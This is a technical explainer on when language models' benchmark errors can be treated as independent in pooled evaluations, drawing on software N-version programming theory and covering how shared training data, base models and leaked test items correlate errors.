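# Conditional independence of models' errors in pooled evaluation, and how shared training breaks it

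## What does it mean for models' errors to be independent, and independent given what?

Developers and outside evaluators measure what a language model can do by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known right answers. Each question or task is called an item, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. A pooled evaluation combines several models' results on the same items into one analysis, such as a leaderboard or a panel of models that vote. People who run pooled evaluations treat each model's results as separate evidence, which is justified only if the models' errors are independent in some sense that must be specified.

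Models' errors are almost never independent outright, because some items are harder than others and models tend to fail on the same ones whatever their origins. Pooled evaluation requires conditional independence, meaning that errors are independent once something else is held fixed, and methods differ in what they hold fixed. Models trained on the same text, or derived from the same earlier model, can satisfy one version of this condition and violate another.

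### The correctness matrix and its uses

The data form a correctness matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item, holding 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a matrix of 1,348 language models by 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The average of a row is a model's accuracy, and the average of a column shows how easy the item was for those models. These averages don't show which items each model got right. Two of the models differ by only seven right answers in total, yet one is better at putting adjectives in order and the other at logical deduction.

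Evaluators use such a matrix in three main ways. One is to estimate ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses the results of 24 language models on logical proof tasks to place models and items on a common scale, models by ability and items by difficulty. Another is to rank models, though rankings can be fragile. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's score depended on whether the correct answer happened to be "Yes" or "No", or A or B. When they removed that contribution, two models only 14 right answers apart moved hundreds of places in opposite directions.

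The remaining use is to let models vote or grade. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their majority verdict with that of 100 human annotators. Here a 1 in the matrix means that a judge matched the human majority. Outside an experiment, people often ask models because they have no answer key, so the matrix of right and wrong verdicts exists but can't be observed.

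### Independence, with a worked example

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Equivalently, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. They are conditionally independent given a third quantity if the same holds once we know the value of that quantity. Neither independence nor conditional independence implies the other.

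Suppose two models, A and B, each err on 20% of a benchmark's items. Half the items are easy, and neither model ever errs on them. The other half are hard, and on each of these a model errs with probability 40%, whether or not the other does. Both models then err on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the hard items and none of the easy ones, or 8% of all items. If their errors were independent over the whole benchmark, both would err on only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. So the errors are independent given the item but dependent over the whole benchmark. The models don't influence each other, but if A errs, the item must be hard, so B's chance of erring on it is 40% instead of 20%.

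The general result comes from software engineering. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote settles the output. They let the probability of failure vary with the input. Write d for this difficulty and p for its average over inputs. The probability that two independently written programs both fail on a random input is then

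P(both fail) = p² + Var(d).

In the example, d is 0 or 0.4 with equal frequency, so its squared mean and its variance are both 0.04, and they add up to the 8%. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent over inputs only if d is constant, apart from inputs that never occur in practice. They thought a constant d was unlikely in most applications, and it is hardly desirable in a benchmark. The departure from independence depends on how much difficulty varies, not on how high it is, so models taking a uniformly hard test would share many errors, but their errors would be uncorrelated.

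However, difficulty can differ between kinds of program. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes an extension in which two programs come from different development methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. If the items hard for B had been exactly the half that were easy for A, the two would never have erred together. Models that differ enough can therefore, in principle, err together less often than independent ones.

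### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the error correlation φ. Give each model a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, and φ is the Pearson correlation between the two columns of numbers. For A and B the covariance is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04 and each variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so φ = 0.25. Turned round, the definition becomes an identity, which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of models that check the same claims:

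P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. From it an evaluator can work out how often a second model will be wrong on the very items that the first gets wrong. Being wrong together is not quite the same as agreeing, since on an item with four options two models can pick different wrong ones.

For a larger set of k models, Kohli borrows a formula from survey statistics, with φ now the average over all pairs:

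effective number of models = k / (1 + (k−1)φ).

A set of correlated models can be summarized by the number of independent models whose average would be equally precise. If k error indicators have equal variance and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average is (1 + (k−1)φ)/k times that of a single indicator. For m independent indicators, the factor is 1/m. Setting the two factors equal gives m = k/(1 + (k−1)φ). At φ = 0.25, two models count as 1.6 independent models and nine count as 3. No panel, however large, reaches 4, because m levels off at 1/φ as k grows.

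Both formulas use correlation over items, so both show dependence even when the models are independent given the item. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured correlation both over items and given the item. They had 15 open-weight models estimate quantities that people can only guess at, and each model answered each of 529 questions about 350 times. The errors are numerical (how many orders of magnitude an estimate is off), so the correlations are not φ, but the same reasoning applies. They grouped answers from one model into teams and subtracted the model's average error on the item in that run. The remaining errors were uncorrelated between teammates (−0.010 to +0.032). Over items, two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906 and answers from different models at 0.591. By the formula above, thirty answers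 are worth 1.10 independent ones at the first correlation and 1.65 at the second. Averaging a team of thirty reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single answer, even though the teammates were independent given the item.

A high correlation over items is therefore weak evidence against independence given the item. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) studied an automatic checker marking groups of eight answers, where each group came from the same small model answering one mathematics problem. The checker's mistakes within a group correlated at 0.530. But the checker made hardly any mistakes on some problems and many on others, which alone would create a positive correlation, so Xin does not claim to have refuted independence given the problem.

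### Four things to hold fixed

| Held fixed | What independence then means | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| The true label | Among items with the same right answer, one model's error carries no information about another's | Combining votes without an answer key |
| The item, or its difficulty | The same, on a single item or among equally hard items | Testing for shared error beyond difficulty |
| The models' ability, with the item's parameters | The same, once ability and difficulty are both known | Item response theory |
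| The training data | Models that learned from the same known data differ only by unrelated chance | Ensembles of randomised models |

In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) assume that classifiers' errors on yes/no questions are independent given the true label, so that they can rank the classifiers without an answer key. They expect this to hold roughly for advisers who have not talked to each other, or for algorithms built on different principles or separate sources of information. It does not hold for models A and B. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for half of the easy items and half of the hard ones. The label then gives no information about difficulty, and among the "yes" items the two models still err together 8% of the time, with φ at 0.25.

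Suppose instead that all items are equally hard for models in general, but A and B share a bias towards "yes", so that they never err when "yes" is right and each err 40% of the time, independently, when "no" is right. If the two answers are equally common, the error rates, the overlap and φ are the same as before, but the errors are now independent given the label and dependent given general difficulty. So φ cannot be used to tell the two cases apart. Patterns like this do occur. For a navigation task in BIG-Bench Hard, Luo and colleagues mapped items by which models succeed on them, and the 145 items with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 with "Yes" another.

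**The item or its difficulty.** An item's difficulty depends on who is attempting it. Eckhardt and Lee define difficulty as the share of a population of programs that fails on an input. Kohli sorts items into three bands by how much the human annotators disagreed, and asks whether the judges err independently given the band and the right label. The choice of definition matters a great deal when models are related. Suppose the population consists of descendants of one base model, which learned a false answer to some item. If every descendant fails on that item, it counts as maximally difficult, and conditioning on difficulty hides the shared error because no correlation remains. Measuring difficulty by human disagreement avoids this problem, but an item that people find easy may be hard for models, and a broad band still mixes easier and harder items, which produces correlation as in the worked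 example.

"Independent given the item" is meaningful only if something still varies once the item is fixed. If two particular models each give the same answer every time, each is simply right or wrong on that item. In Eckhardt and Lee's account, the choice of programs from the population varies, and in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, the answers vary across repeated samples. Independence can also hold on average across a population but fail for a particular pair. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two programs from such a population are negatively dependent if they have no failures in common. They compare this to tossing a coin twice and getting two heads, which does not prove that the coin is biased.

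**Ability.** Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models first developed for human examinations, gives the probability of a right answer from the respondent's ability and the item's parameters. Ability, written θ, is a latent trait: nobody observes it, and the analyst infers it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the one-parameter version the probability depends only on the margin by which the ability θᵢ of model i exceeds the difficulty bⱼ of item j:

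P(model i answers item j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half, and at a margin of 1 it is about 73%. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination aⱼ, which sets how sharply success on the item depends on the margin:

P(model i answers item j correctly) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), with aⱼ > 0.

With aⱼ = 2, a margin of 1 gives about 88%. With either value of aⱼ, the model with higher θ has the better predicted chance on every item, so the scheme does not exactly fit a pair in which each model does better on some tasks, like the two that Luo and colleagues compare.

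To estimate the parameters, an analyst finds the values that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the cells in the correctness matrix. Multiplying these probabilities is valid only under local independence, which *Spatial Dependencies in Item Response Theory* (2025) defines as answers being independent given ability and the item parameters. Arkoudas and Batzoglou discuss how this fails across items: several problems may be solvable with the same trick, so a model that has the trick solves them all. Because the product runs over models as well as items, it also requires that two different models succeed and fail independently of each other, given their abilities and the item parameters. That is a strong assumption for two releases of one base model, though a modest one for people taking an exam in silence.

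Conditioning on models' ability but not on question difficulty is not enough to make their errors independent. Models A and B, for example, each have a fixed error rate of 20%, yet their errors are correlated.

A model's training data are what it learned from before anyone evaluated it. For a language model, they are mostly a very large body of text. Test data are the benchmark's items, which are the same for all models in a pooled evaluation by design. The concern here is that the models' training data may also overlap, and the evaluator rarely knows what those data were. Parisi and colleagues assume this lack of knowledge in their set-up, where all classifiers get the same test questions but each one's training set is undisclosed.

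Popov and Littlewood worked out a close analogue. In their model, two program versions fail independently on any given input. Developers then debug each version with a randomly chosen suite of tests, repairing every fault the tests expose. If each version gets its own independently chosen suite, the failures remain independent given the input. If both get the same suite, the probability that both fail on an input rises by the variance, across suites, of the probability that a debugged version fails on that input. The failures are still independent given both the input and the suite. Popov and Littlewood suggest that the same mathematics applies to anything the versions have in common, including a mistaken instruction sent to every team.

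A shared training corpus can make errors dependent in the same way. Suppose A and B learn from one corpus that contains the facts needed for half of the hard items, and each errs on 10% of those and 70% of the other hard items. Each still errs on 40% of hard items and 20% of all items. But both now err together on 25% of hard items, the average of 0.1² and 0.7², instead of the 16% expected with separate, unrelated corpora. Over the whole benchmark, φ rises from 0.25 to 0.53. An evaluator who knew which facts the corpus contained could condition on that as well as on difficulty, and the errors would again be independent. Without that knowledge, the evaluator can't tell what caused the correlation. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that knowledge acquired from similar text, properties of the items and mistakes in the answer key would all produce the correlations they found between models.

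## When does independence given the training data actually hold?

Models are independent given their training data if, once the data are fixed, they differ only because of independent random choices. Some older machine-learning methods meet this condition by construction. In bagging, an algorithm draws many random samples with replacement from one training set, trains a classifier on each, and combines the classifiers' predictions by vote. A random forest applies bagging to decision trees and also randomly chooses which features each tree may use.

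Lopes (2019), in *Estimating the Algorithmic Variance of Randomized Ensembles via the Bootstrap*, writes every classifier in such a collection as

Qᵢ(x) = g(x, D, ξᵢ).

Here x is the item, D is the training set, g is a fixed function that stands for the whole training procedure, and ξᵢ stands for all the random choices behind classifier i. The ξᵢ are identically distributed and independent of D and of each other. In bagging, ξᵢ determines which examples end up in the i-th sample. Once D is fixed, only ξᵢ varies between classifiers, so they are independent and identically distributed given D, as Lopes also points out in *Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles*. Conversely, under a mild technical condition, any classifiers that are independent and identically distributed given D have a representation of this form.

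### What the representation requires

For models to be independent and identically distributed given the training data D, they must all come from one procedure. For language models, this would mean the same architecture, code and settings. If two developers apply different procedures to the same D, and each fixes its procedure in advance, their models are still independent given D but not identically distributed. If one developer adjusts its procedure after seeing the other's model, independence can fail too.

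Each model also needs fresh randomness, such as its own random starting weights and its own ordering of the training examples. Two fine-tunes of one base model don't have this, because they share every random choice that went into the base. An evaluator could restore independence by including the base model in D, but would then be conditioning on much more than a set of documents.

Finally, the models must share no source of randomness outside D. Distillation violates this condition because randomness in the teacher affects the student through the teacher's outputs.

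Lopes notes that boosting, another way to build a collection of voting classifiers, generally does not fit the representation. A boosting algorithm trains its classifiers in sequence and makes each new one concentrate on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The classifiers therefore do not all have the same distribution, and a random choice in an early one can affect all the later ones.

Independence does hold for repeated answers from a single language model, if the trained model replaces D and the random sampling of words replaces ξᵢ. That is why Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no correlation within a team of answers once they held the item fixed.

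### From one item to a whole benchmark

Independence given D holds for one item at a time, but a pooled evaluation compares whole rows of the correctness matrix. Over many items, the errors of two such models are usually correlated.

Let e_D(x) be the probability that a model trained on D errs on item x, where the only chance involved is in ξ. For two models trained on the same D,

P(both wrong | x, D) = e_D(x)².

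Now let D vary over the training sets that developers might have assembled, and write m(x) for the average of e_D(x) over them. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both wrong | x) = m(x)² + Var_D(e_D(x)).

Averaging over items and subtracting p², where p is the overall error rate, gives the covariance of the two models' errors:

Cov = Var_x(m(x)) + E_x[Var_D(e_D(x))].

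The term Var_x(m(x)) measures common difficulty, the extent to which some items are harder than others whatever the training set. It remains even if each model gets its own independently drawn training set, since the probability that both err on x is then m(x)². Sharing D adds the term E_x[Var_D(e_D(x))]. This term can't be negative, and it is zero only if the error probability doesn't depend on the training set for almost every item. Popov and Littlewood's result for programs debugged with a shared test suite has the same form, with the suite in place of D.

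We can check this against the earlier example of models A and B, whose corpus covered half of the hard items. If every hard item is equally likely to be covered, common difficulty contributes 0.04 to the covariance. Half the items are hard, and their error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 have a variance of 0.09, so the corpus contributes 0.045. Dividing these contributions by 0.16 gives 0.25 and 0.28, which add up to the φ of 0.53 found before.

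An evaluator usually has only one D. The covariance over items is then Var_x(e_D(x)), which is Eckhardt and Lee's formula with e_D(x) as the difficulty. The evaluator can't tell from two models' results how much of this covariance would remain if the models were trained on a different corpus. To separate the two terms, the evaluator needs models trained on other data, or knowledge of what D contains.

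Adding more models from the same procedure does not remove the correlation. Zhu (2018), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, considers classifiers that answer yes/no questions, and looks at correlations among items with the same right answer. Zhu calls independence there unrealistic, because the classifiers typically use the same training data to estimate the same quantity. For collections built by one random procedure, Zhu suggests that a constant correlation λ between every pair is more realistic. If r is the average rate at which the classifiers answer "yes" when "yes" is right, the number of "yes" votes among n classifiers has variance

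n²λr(1−r) + n(1−λ)r(1−r).

Dividing the variance of the number of "yes" votes by n² gives the variance of their share, which levels off at λr(1−r) as n grows. Zhu also considers a case in which a classifier's correlations with the others decay as γ, γ², γ³ and so on. The variance of the share then goes to zero, and dependence only slows the convergence. But a common training set produces no such decay, because the hundredth classifier has as much in common with the first as the second does.

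### A corpus with gaps

Models' errors can overlap heavily even without common difficulty. Suppose each benchmark item depends on one fact, and any given corpus lacks that fact with probability 0.2. A model errs with probability 0.8 if its corpus lacks the fact and 0.05 otherwise, so its overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%. Every item has this same error rate when averaged over possible corpora, so no item is harder than another and the common-difficulty term is zero.

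If two models have independent corpora, both err on 0.2² = 4% of items. If they share a corpus, both err on

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 13%.

The two models' errors have a covariance of 0.09 and a φ of 0.56, entirely because the models share a training corpus. On any item, the errors are independent once we know whether the corpus contains the relevant fact.

If all the models were trained on a single corpus, most of them would fail the fifth of the items that fall in its gaps. Those items are hard only for models trained on that corpus, since another corpus would have different gaps, but an evaluator who saw only these models would naturally conclude that the items are hard in general.

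Training more models on the same data does not supply the missing facts either. Lopes describes how the error rate of a growing collection of classifiers settles at a limit that depends on D when D stays fixed. *Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles* illustrates this with 1,000 random forests of 500 trees each, all trained on one data set, whose error rates fluctuate around a common limit. Adding trees shrinks these fluctuations, called the algorithmic variance, without changing the limit. For yes/no questions, an unlimited panel is wrong on exactly those items where e_D(x) exceeds one half. In the example these are the items whose fact is missing, so an unlimited panel with a shared corpus is wrong on 20% of items, as often as one model.

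### Training data that overlap in part

Developers seldom train on identical data. More realistically, two developers use a common corpus C, such as a public crawl of the web, and each adds private data. Their models then no longer fit the form g(x, D, ξᵢ) with the same D. But if the private data sets are independent draws given C, we can treat each one as part of its model's random choices ξᵢ and replace D with C. The representation then holds again, so on any item the models are independent given C.

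The same decomposition holds when models share only part of their training data, C, with e_C(x) as the error probability averaged over the private data. The overlap adds E_x[Var_C(e_C(x))] to the covariance. This is at most what sharing all the data would add, because averaging over the private data cannot increase the variance.

Suppose C lacks the needed fact with probability 0.4 and a developer's private data lack it with probability 0.5, independently. A model still lacks the fact with probability 0.2 and so still errs on 20% of items. If C contains the fact, a model errs with probability 0.05. If C lacks it, the private data supply it half the time, so a model errs with probability (0.8 + 0.05)/2 = 0.425. Both models err on 0.4 × 0.425² + 0.6 × 0.05² = 7.4% of items. In the table, a panel is wrong if more than half of its members are wrong.

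| Training data | Two models both wrong | φ | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong | Majority of an unlimited panel wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared corpus | 13% | 0.56 | 18.5% | 18.9% | 20% |
| Common corpus plus private data | 7.4% | 0.21 | 16.0% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Separate corpora | 4% | 0 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0% |

When the models' training data partly overlap, conditioning on ability does not make their errors independent. Here both models have the same ability, each erring on 20% of items, and all items are equally difficult when averaged over possible corpora. Their errors still correlate at 0.21 and become independent only when we also condition on the contents of C.

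The bottom two rows also show that the effective number of models does not by itself determine how accurate a majority vote is. At φ = 0.21 the effective number never exceeds 4.7, yet the majority vote of an unlimited panel makes no mistakes, because fewer than half the members err even on items missing from C. The effective number describes the precision of an average, while the majority vote depends on whether the error probability is above or below one half.

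The developers' private data must be independent given C. If both developers buy the same archive of textbooks, that archive belongs in C. If one developer examines the other's model and chooses data to fill that model's gaps, the errors can become negatively dependent.

### The parallel in software reliability

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, the majority-vote approach that Eckhardt and Lee studied. Eckhardt and Lee defined "independently developed" programs as random draws from the population of programs that might be written. They stressed that this independence applies only to how the programs are selected and does not imply that the programs fail independently.

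Even rare shared failures can make a majority vote much less reliable than independence would predict. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and no input defeats more than 10% of programs. A single program fails with probability 0.0002. A majority vote of five programs reduces this by about two orders of magnitude, while independence would predict a reduction of more than five orders of magnitude. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough under independence.

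If more than half the population fails on some inputs, adding versions can raise the failure probability. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure probability is lowest with seven versions and rises after that. With the shared corpus in the table, five models also do slightly worse than three. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting is, on average, no worse than a single version if no more than half the population fails on any input. An average failure rate below one half does not guarantee this.

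Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of occasions, and two fail together on 0.37%. If their failures were independent, the second figure would be about 0.0034%. Once one program has failed, the other fails with probability 0.64.

#### When the methods differ

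Eckhardt and Lee drew all programs from one population. The extension to different development methods that Popov and Littlewood describe comes from Littlewood and Miller, who published it in 1989 in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. The methods might differ in programming language, for example, or in how the teams test. Write θ_A(x) for the probability that a program written by method A fails on input x, and θ_B(x) for method B. (This θ is a difficulty, not the ability of item response theory.) With p_A and p_B as the averages over inputs,

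P(both fail) = p_A·p_B + Cov_x(θ_A(x), θ_B(x)).

The programs still fail independently on any given input, but the covariance can be negative. The same step works for two different training procedures applied to one D, and it turns both variances in the decomposition into covariances. With language models, there is reason to expect the corpus term to stay positive, because a fact missing from the corpus is missing for both procedures.

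Different methods help even when the covariance is positive. Because

E[θ_A·θ_B] = ½E[θ_A²] + ½E[θ_B²] − ½E[(θ_A − θ_B)²],

a mixed pair fails together less often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, unless the two methods have the same difficulties. Littlewood and colleagues point out that this doesn't make a mixed pair the best choice. If B produces much worse programs than A, two A programs may be safer than one of each.

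They also warn that diversity can hurt a majority vote among three methods. For example, suppose three groups of items each make up 10% of a benchmark, and every method succeeds on the remaining 70%. Method A fails on groups 1 and 2, B on groups 2 and 3, and C on groups 3 and 1. Each method errs on 20% of items, and any two share only half their errors. But on every item in these groups, two of the three methods fail, so the majority is wrong on 30% of items, compared with 20% for three copies of A.

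Littlewood and colleagues conclude in their review that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They report that Littlewood and Miller computed the correlation from the data of two experiments. It was positive for programs that people had written separately and negative for an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the review calls rather contrived. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies the same model to deep learning, but goes too far in concluding that different difficulty functions will make failures negatively correlated. If the same inputs are hard for two methods, but to different degrees, the difficulty functions differ and the covariance is still positive.

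#### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence in this field used programs that people had written separately. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program processed simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a single set used for all of them could have filtered out the faults they had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

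The programs were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight programs failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. The excess is 100.51 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson had set 2.33 as their threshold for rejecting independence.

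The overlap is clearer in individual pairs of programs. One Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that made one Virginia program fail. Another pair, with 2,297 and 936 failures, failed together 325 times, while independence would predict about two joint failures. Their φ is only about 0.22, so a modest error correlation can go with a very large excess of joint failures when failures are rare.

Knight and Leveson traced many of these failures to particular mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task used. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero but forgot to test for 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

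These results refute independence over inputs, but not independence given the input. Knight and Leveson's null hypothesis gave each program the same chance of failing on every test, and Eckhardt and Lee had shown that failures will be correlated whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers work in complete isolation. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of shared difficulty from that of shared training. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so teaching particular to one university is an unlikely explanation, but education that both groups had received remains a possible one. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application and did not claim that N-version programming fails. Littlewood and colleagues note that, averaged over all possible trios, a majority vote of three programs was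 ten times as reliable as a single program, although some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

#### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200-test screening. Across a million inputs, at least two programs failed together on 429, where independence would predict 115. Changing the language often made no difference. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points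 form an obtuse triangle.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But here the programmers' training was no longer separate, even in principle. Ron and colleagues list shared training corpora, overlapping model lineages and the shared specification among the possible causes of the correlation, and their design does not distinguish between them.

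Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of sharing a model more closely in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 contest-style problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures fell at random among the tests. Significantly more shared failures than expected occurred in 65.9% of pairs on ordinary tests and 71.8% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

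They then measured what share of the reliability gain expected under independence was achieved by majority voting. Across all groups, the share was 43% with three programs and 44% with five. When all the programs in a group came from one model, it fell to 27% with three and 24% with five. Programs from one model are repeated draws with fresh randomness, so they come close to the conditions of Lopes's representation, and they benefited least from voting. Prompt style made almost no difference to the overlap.

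The shortfall from 100% can reflect differences in test difficulty as well as shared training. Nogueira and colleagues calculate the expected gain as if all tests of a problem were equally hard, so tests that are hard for every model would reduce the achieved share even if the models had entirely separate corpora. Analyzing edge cases separately reduces this problem, but tests within each category still differ in difficulty. The gap between same-model and mixed groups is better evidence that a common origin matters, because both kinds of group faced tests from the same set of problems.

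## Why do shared data, common base models and distillation break it?

Models from different developers can share more than pretraining text, the documents used in the first and largest stage of training. They may have seen the same benchmark items, descend from one base model, learn from one teacher model's outputs, or go through similar post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. Any of these can make the models' errors dependent even when the true label, the item's general difficulty and the models' abilities are held fixed. These sources of dependence differ in what an evaluator must hold fixed in addition to the pretraining text.

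| What the models share | Independent given the pretraining corpora? | What else to hold fixed | Evidence that it makes errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps and falsehoods in the corpora | Yes | Nothing | Experiments on small classifiers; inferred for language models |
| Leaked test items in the corpora | Yes | Nothing | Inferred |
| A base model | No | The base model | Mixed experiments; comparisons of model families |
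| A teacher | No | The outputs the students learned from | Experiments on agreement and on the transfer of traits and skills |
| Post-training data and practice | No | The post-training data, and any model that wrote or rated them | Inferred |

### Gaps and falsehoods in common text

A missing fact and a false statement both lead to shared errors, but a false statement is more likely to lead to the same wrong answer. Suppose a question has four options and the corpus lacks the fact needed to answer it. Two models that guess at random are both wrong 56% of the time, and they choose the same wrong option in only a third of those cases. If the corpus instead contains a false answer, and each model independently repeats it with probability 0.8, both give that wrong answer 64% of the time.

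This can happen even if two developers' corpora share no documents, because a misconception repeated across the web will turn up in any large crawl. If the population of possible corpora consists of web crawls, the misconception adds to common difficulty, because it makes the item hard for every model in the population. If the population also includes corpora without the misconception, the misconception adds to the corpus term.

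Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) come close to isolating the corpus term with an experiment in *Picking on the Same Person*. They used credit and census records to train two or three models, each of which predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In one condition all the models learned from the same sample of people, and in the other each model learned from its own sample of the same size from the same source. They divided the rate at which every model failed the same person by the product of the models' failure rates, so a value of 1 means independence.

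Sharing the sample generally raised this ratio while leaving the error rates almost unchanged, though separate samples sometimes gave a similar or even higher ratio. The two conditions converged as the samples grew. The decomposition predicts this convergence, because large samples from one source are nearly interchangeable and vary little. For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence about language models. Two huge crawls of the web would also be nearly interchangeable, but models trained on them could still share all the errors that the web as a whole induces.

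Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared the effects of data, architecture and random seed in image recognition. They paired ResNet-50, a standard classifier, with models that differed from it in various ways, and counted the ImageNet images that exactly one of the two got right. They used models that were between 74% and 78% accurate so that differences in accuracy wouldn't drive the result. If the errors of two such models were independent, exactly one model would be right on about 36% of images.

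A second ResNet-50 with a new random start differed from the first on 8.5% of images. Other architectures trained on the same images differed on 10% to 15%, and models trained on other data differed on 12% to 23%. Calculated from these shares and the accuracies, φ is about 0.77 for the new random start and about 0.37 for ALIGN, the most different model. These figures include common difficulty, so they don't measure the effect of shared training alone.

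The effect of data is also less clear than the ordering suggests. One model in the other-data group, pretrained on a larger dataset related to ImageNet, differed from ResNet-50 on 12.5% of images. A larger model of the same type, trained on ImageNet alone, differed on 14.7%. The biggest differences came from ALIGN and CLIP, which learned to match web images to their captions, so both their training objective and their data were different. The experiment shows that changing several things together makes errors much less correlated, but it doesn't show how much of that is due to the data.

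For language models, the claim that shared web text causes shared errors is mostly an inference. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers to questions about 300 writing systems from models in four families. The models over-attributed and under-attributed the same features in nearly the same way. The paper attributes this to all four families being trained on the same web text, which is plausible, but the comparison did not include a model trained on anything else.

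### Leaked test items

Benchmark items leak into training data when someone posts them online with their answers and a web crawl picks them up. This leakage makes models get the same items right, which raises φ just as getting the same items wrong does.

Suppose half of a benchmark's items leaked into the training corpus of each of two models. Each model never errs on the items that leaked into its corpus and errs independently on 20% of the others, so its error rate is 10%. If the same half leaked into both corpora, both models err on 0.5 × 0.2² = 2% of items. Independence would predict 1%, and the error correlation φ is 0.11. If a separate random half leaked into each corpus, only a quarter of the items are new to both models. Both then err on 0.25 × 0.2² = 1% of items, and φ is zero. The correlation therefore comes from a common source of leaks, such as one public repository that every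 crawl includes, rather than from leakage itself.

Conditioning on ability does not remove this dependence. The leaked items are easy only for the models that saw them, so no single difficulty per item fits both groups of models. Errors are independent again once the evaluator also conditions on which items each corpus contained. Mistakes in the answer key can leak too. Models that memorized them give the same wrong answers, and an evaluator who uses the same key marks those answers correct.

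There is little direct evidence that leakage of test items into training data makes models' errors correlate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' signed errors (forecast minus outcome) correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some results bunched at the extremes, as they would if the outcomes had been in a model's training data. According to the study, this is consistent with leakage for some of the questions. Testing the effect of leakage would require versions of the same model trained with and without the leaked items.

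### One base model

Fine-tunes of one base model inherit its random choices as well as its training data D, which adds a further term to the overlap of their errors. Let B be the base model and e_B(x) the probability that a fine-tune of B errs on item x. Averaged over all the base models that training on D could have produced, this probability is e_D(x). For two fine-tunes of one base,

P(both wrong | x, D) = e_D(x)² + Var_B(e_B(x)).

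Two models trained separately on D would both err with probability e_D(x)², so the variance term is the amount the common base adds to the probability that both err. It has the same form as the term for a shared corpus. Suppose that, for each item, one training run in five produces a base whose fine-tunes err on it 80% of the time, and the other runs produce bases whose fine-tunes err on it 5% of the time. A fine-tune then errs on 20% of items overall, and two fine-tunes of one base both err on 13%, which gives a φ of 0.56. These figures are the same as for the corpus with gaps, although here the corpus has no gaps and all items are equally hard.

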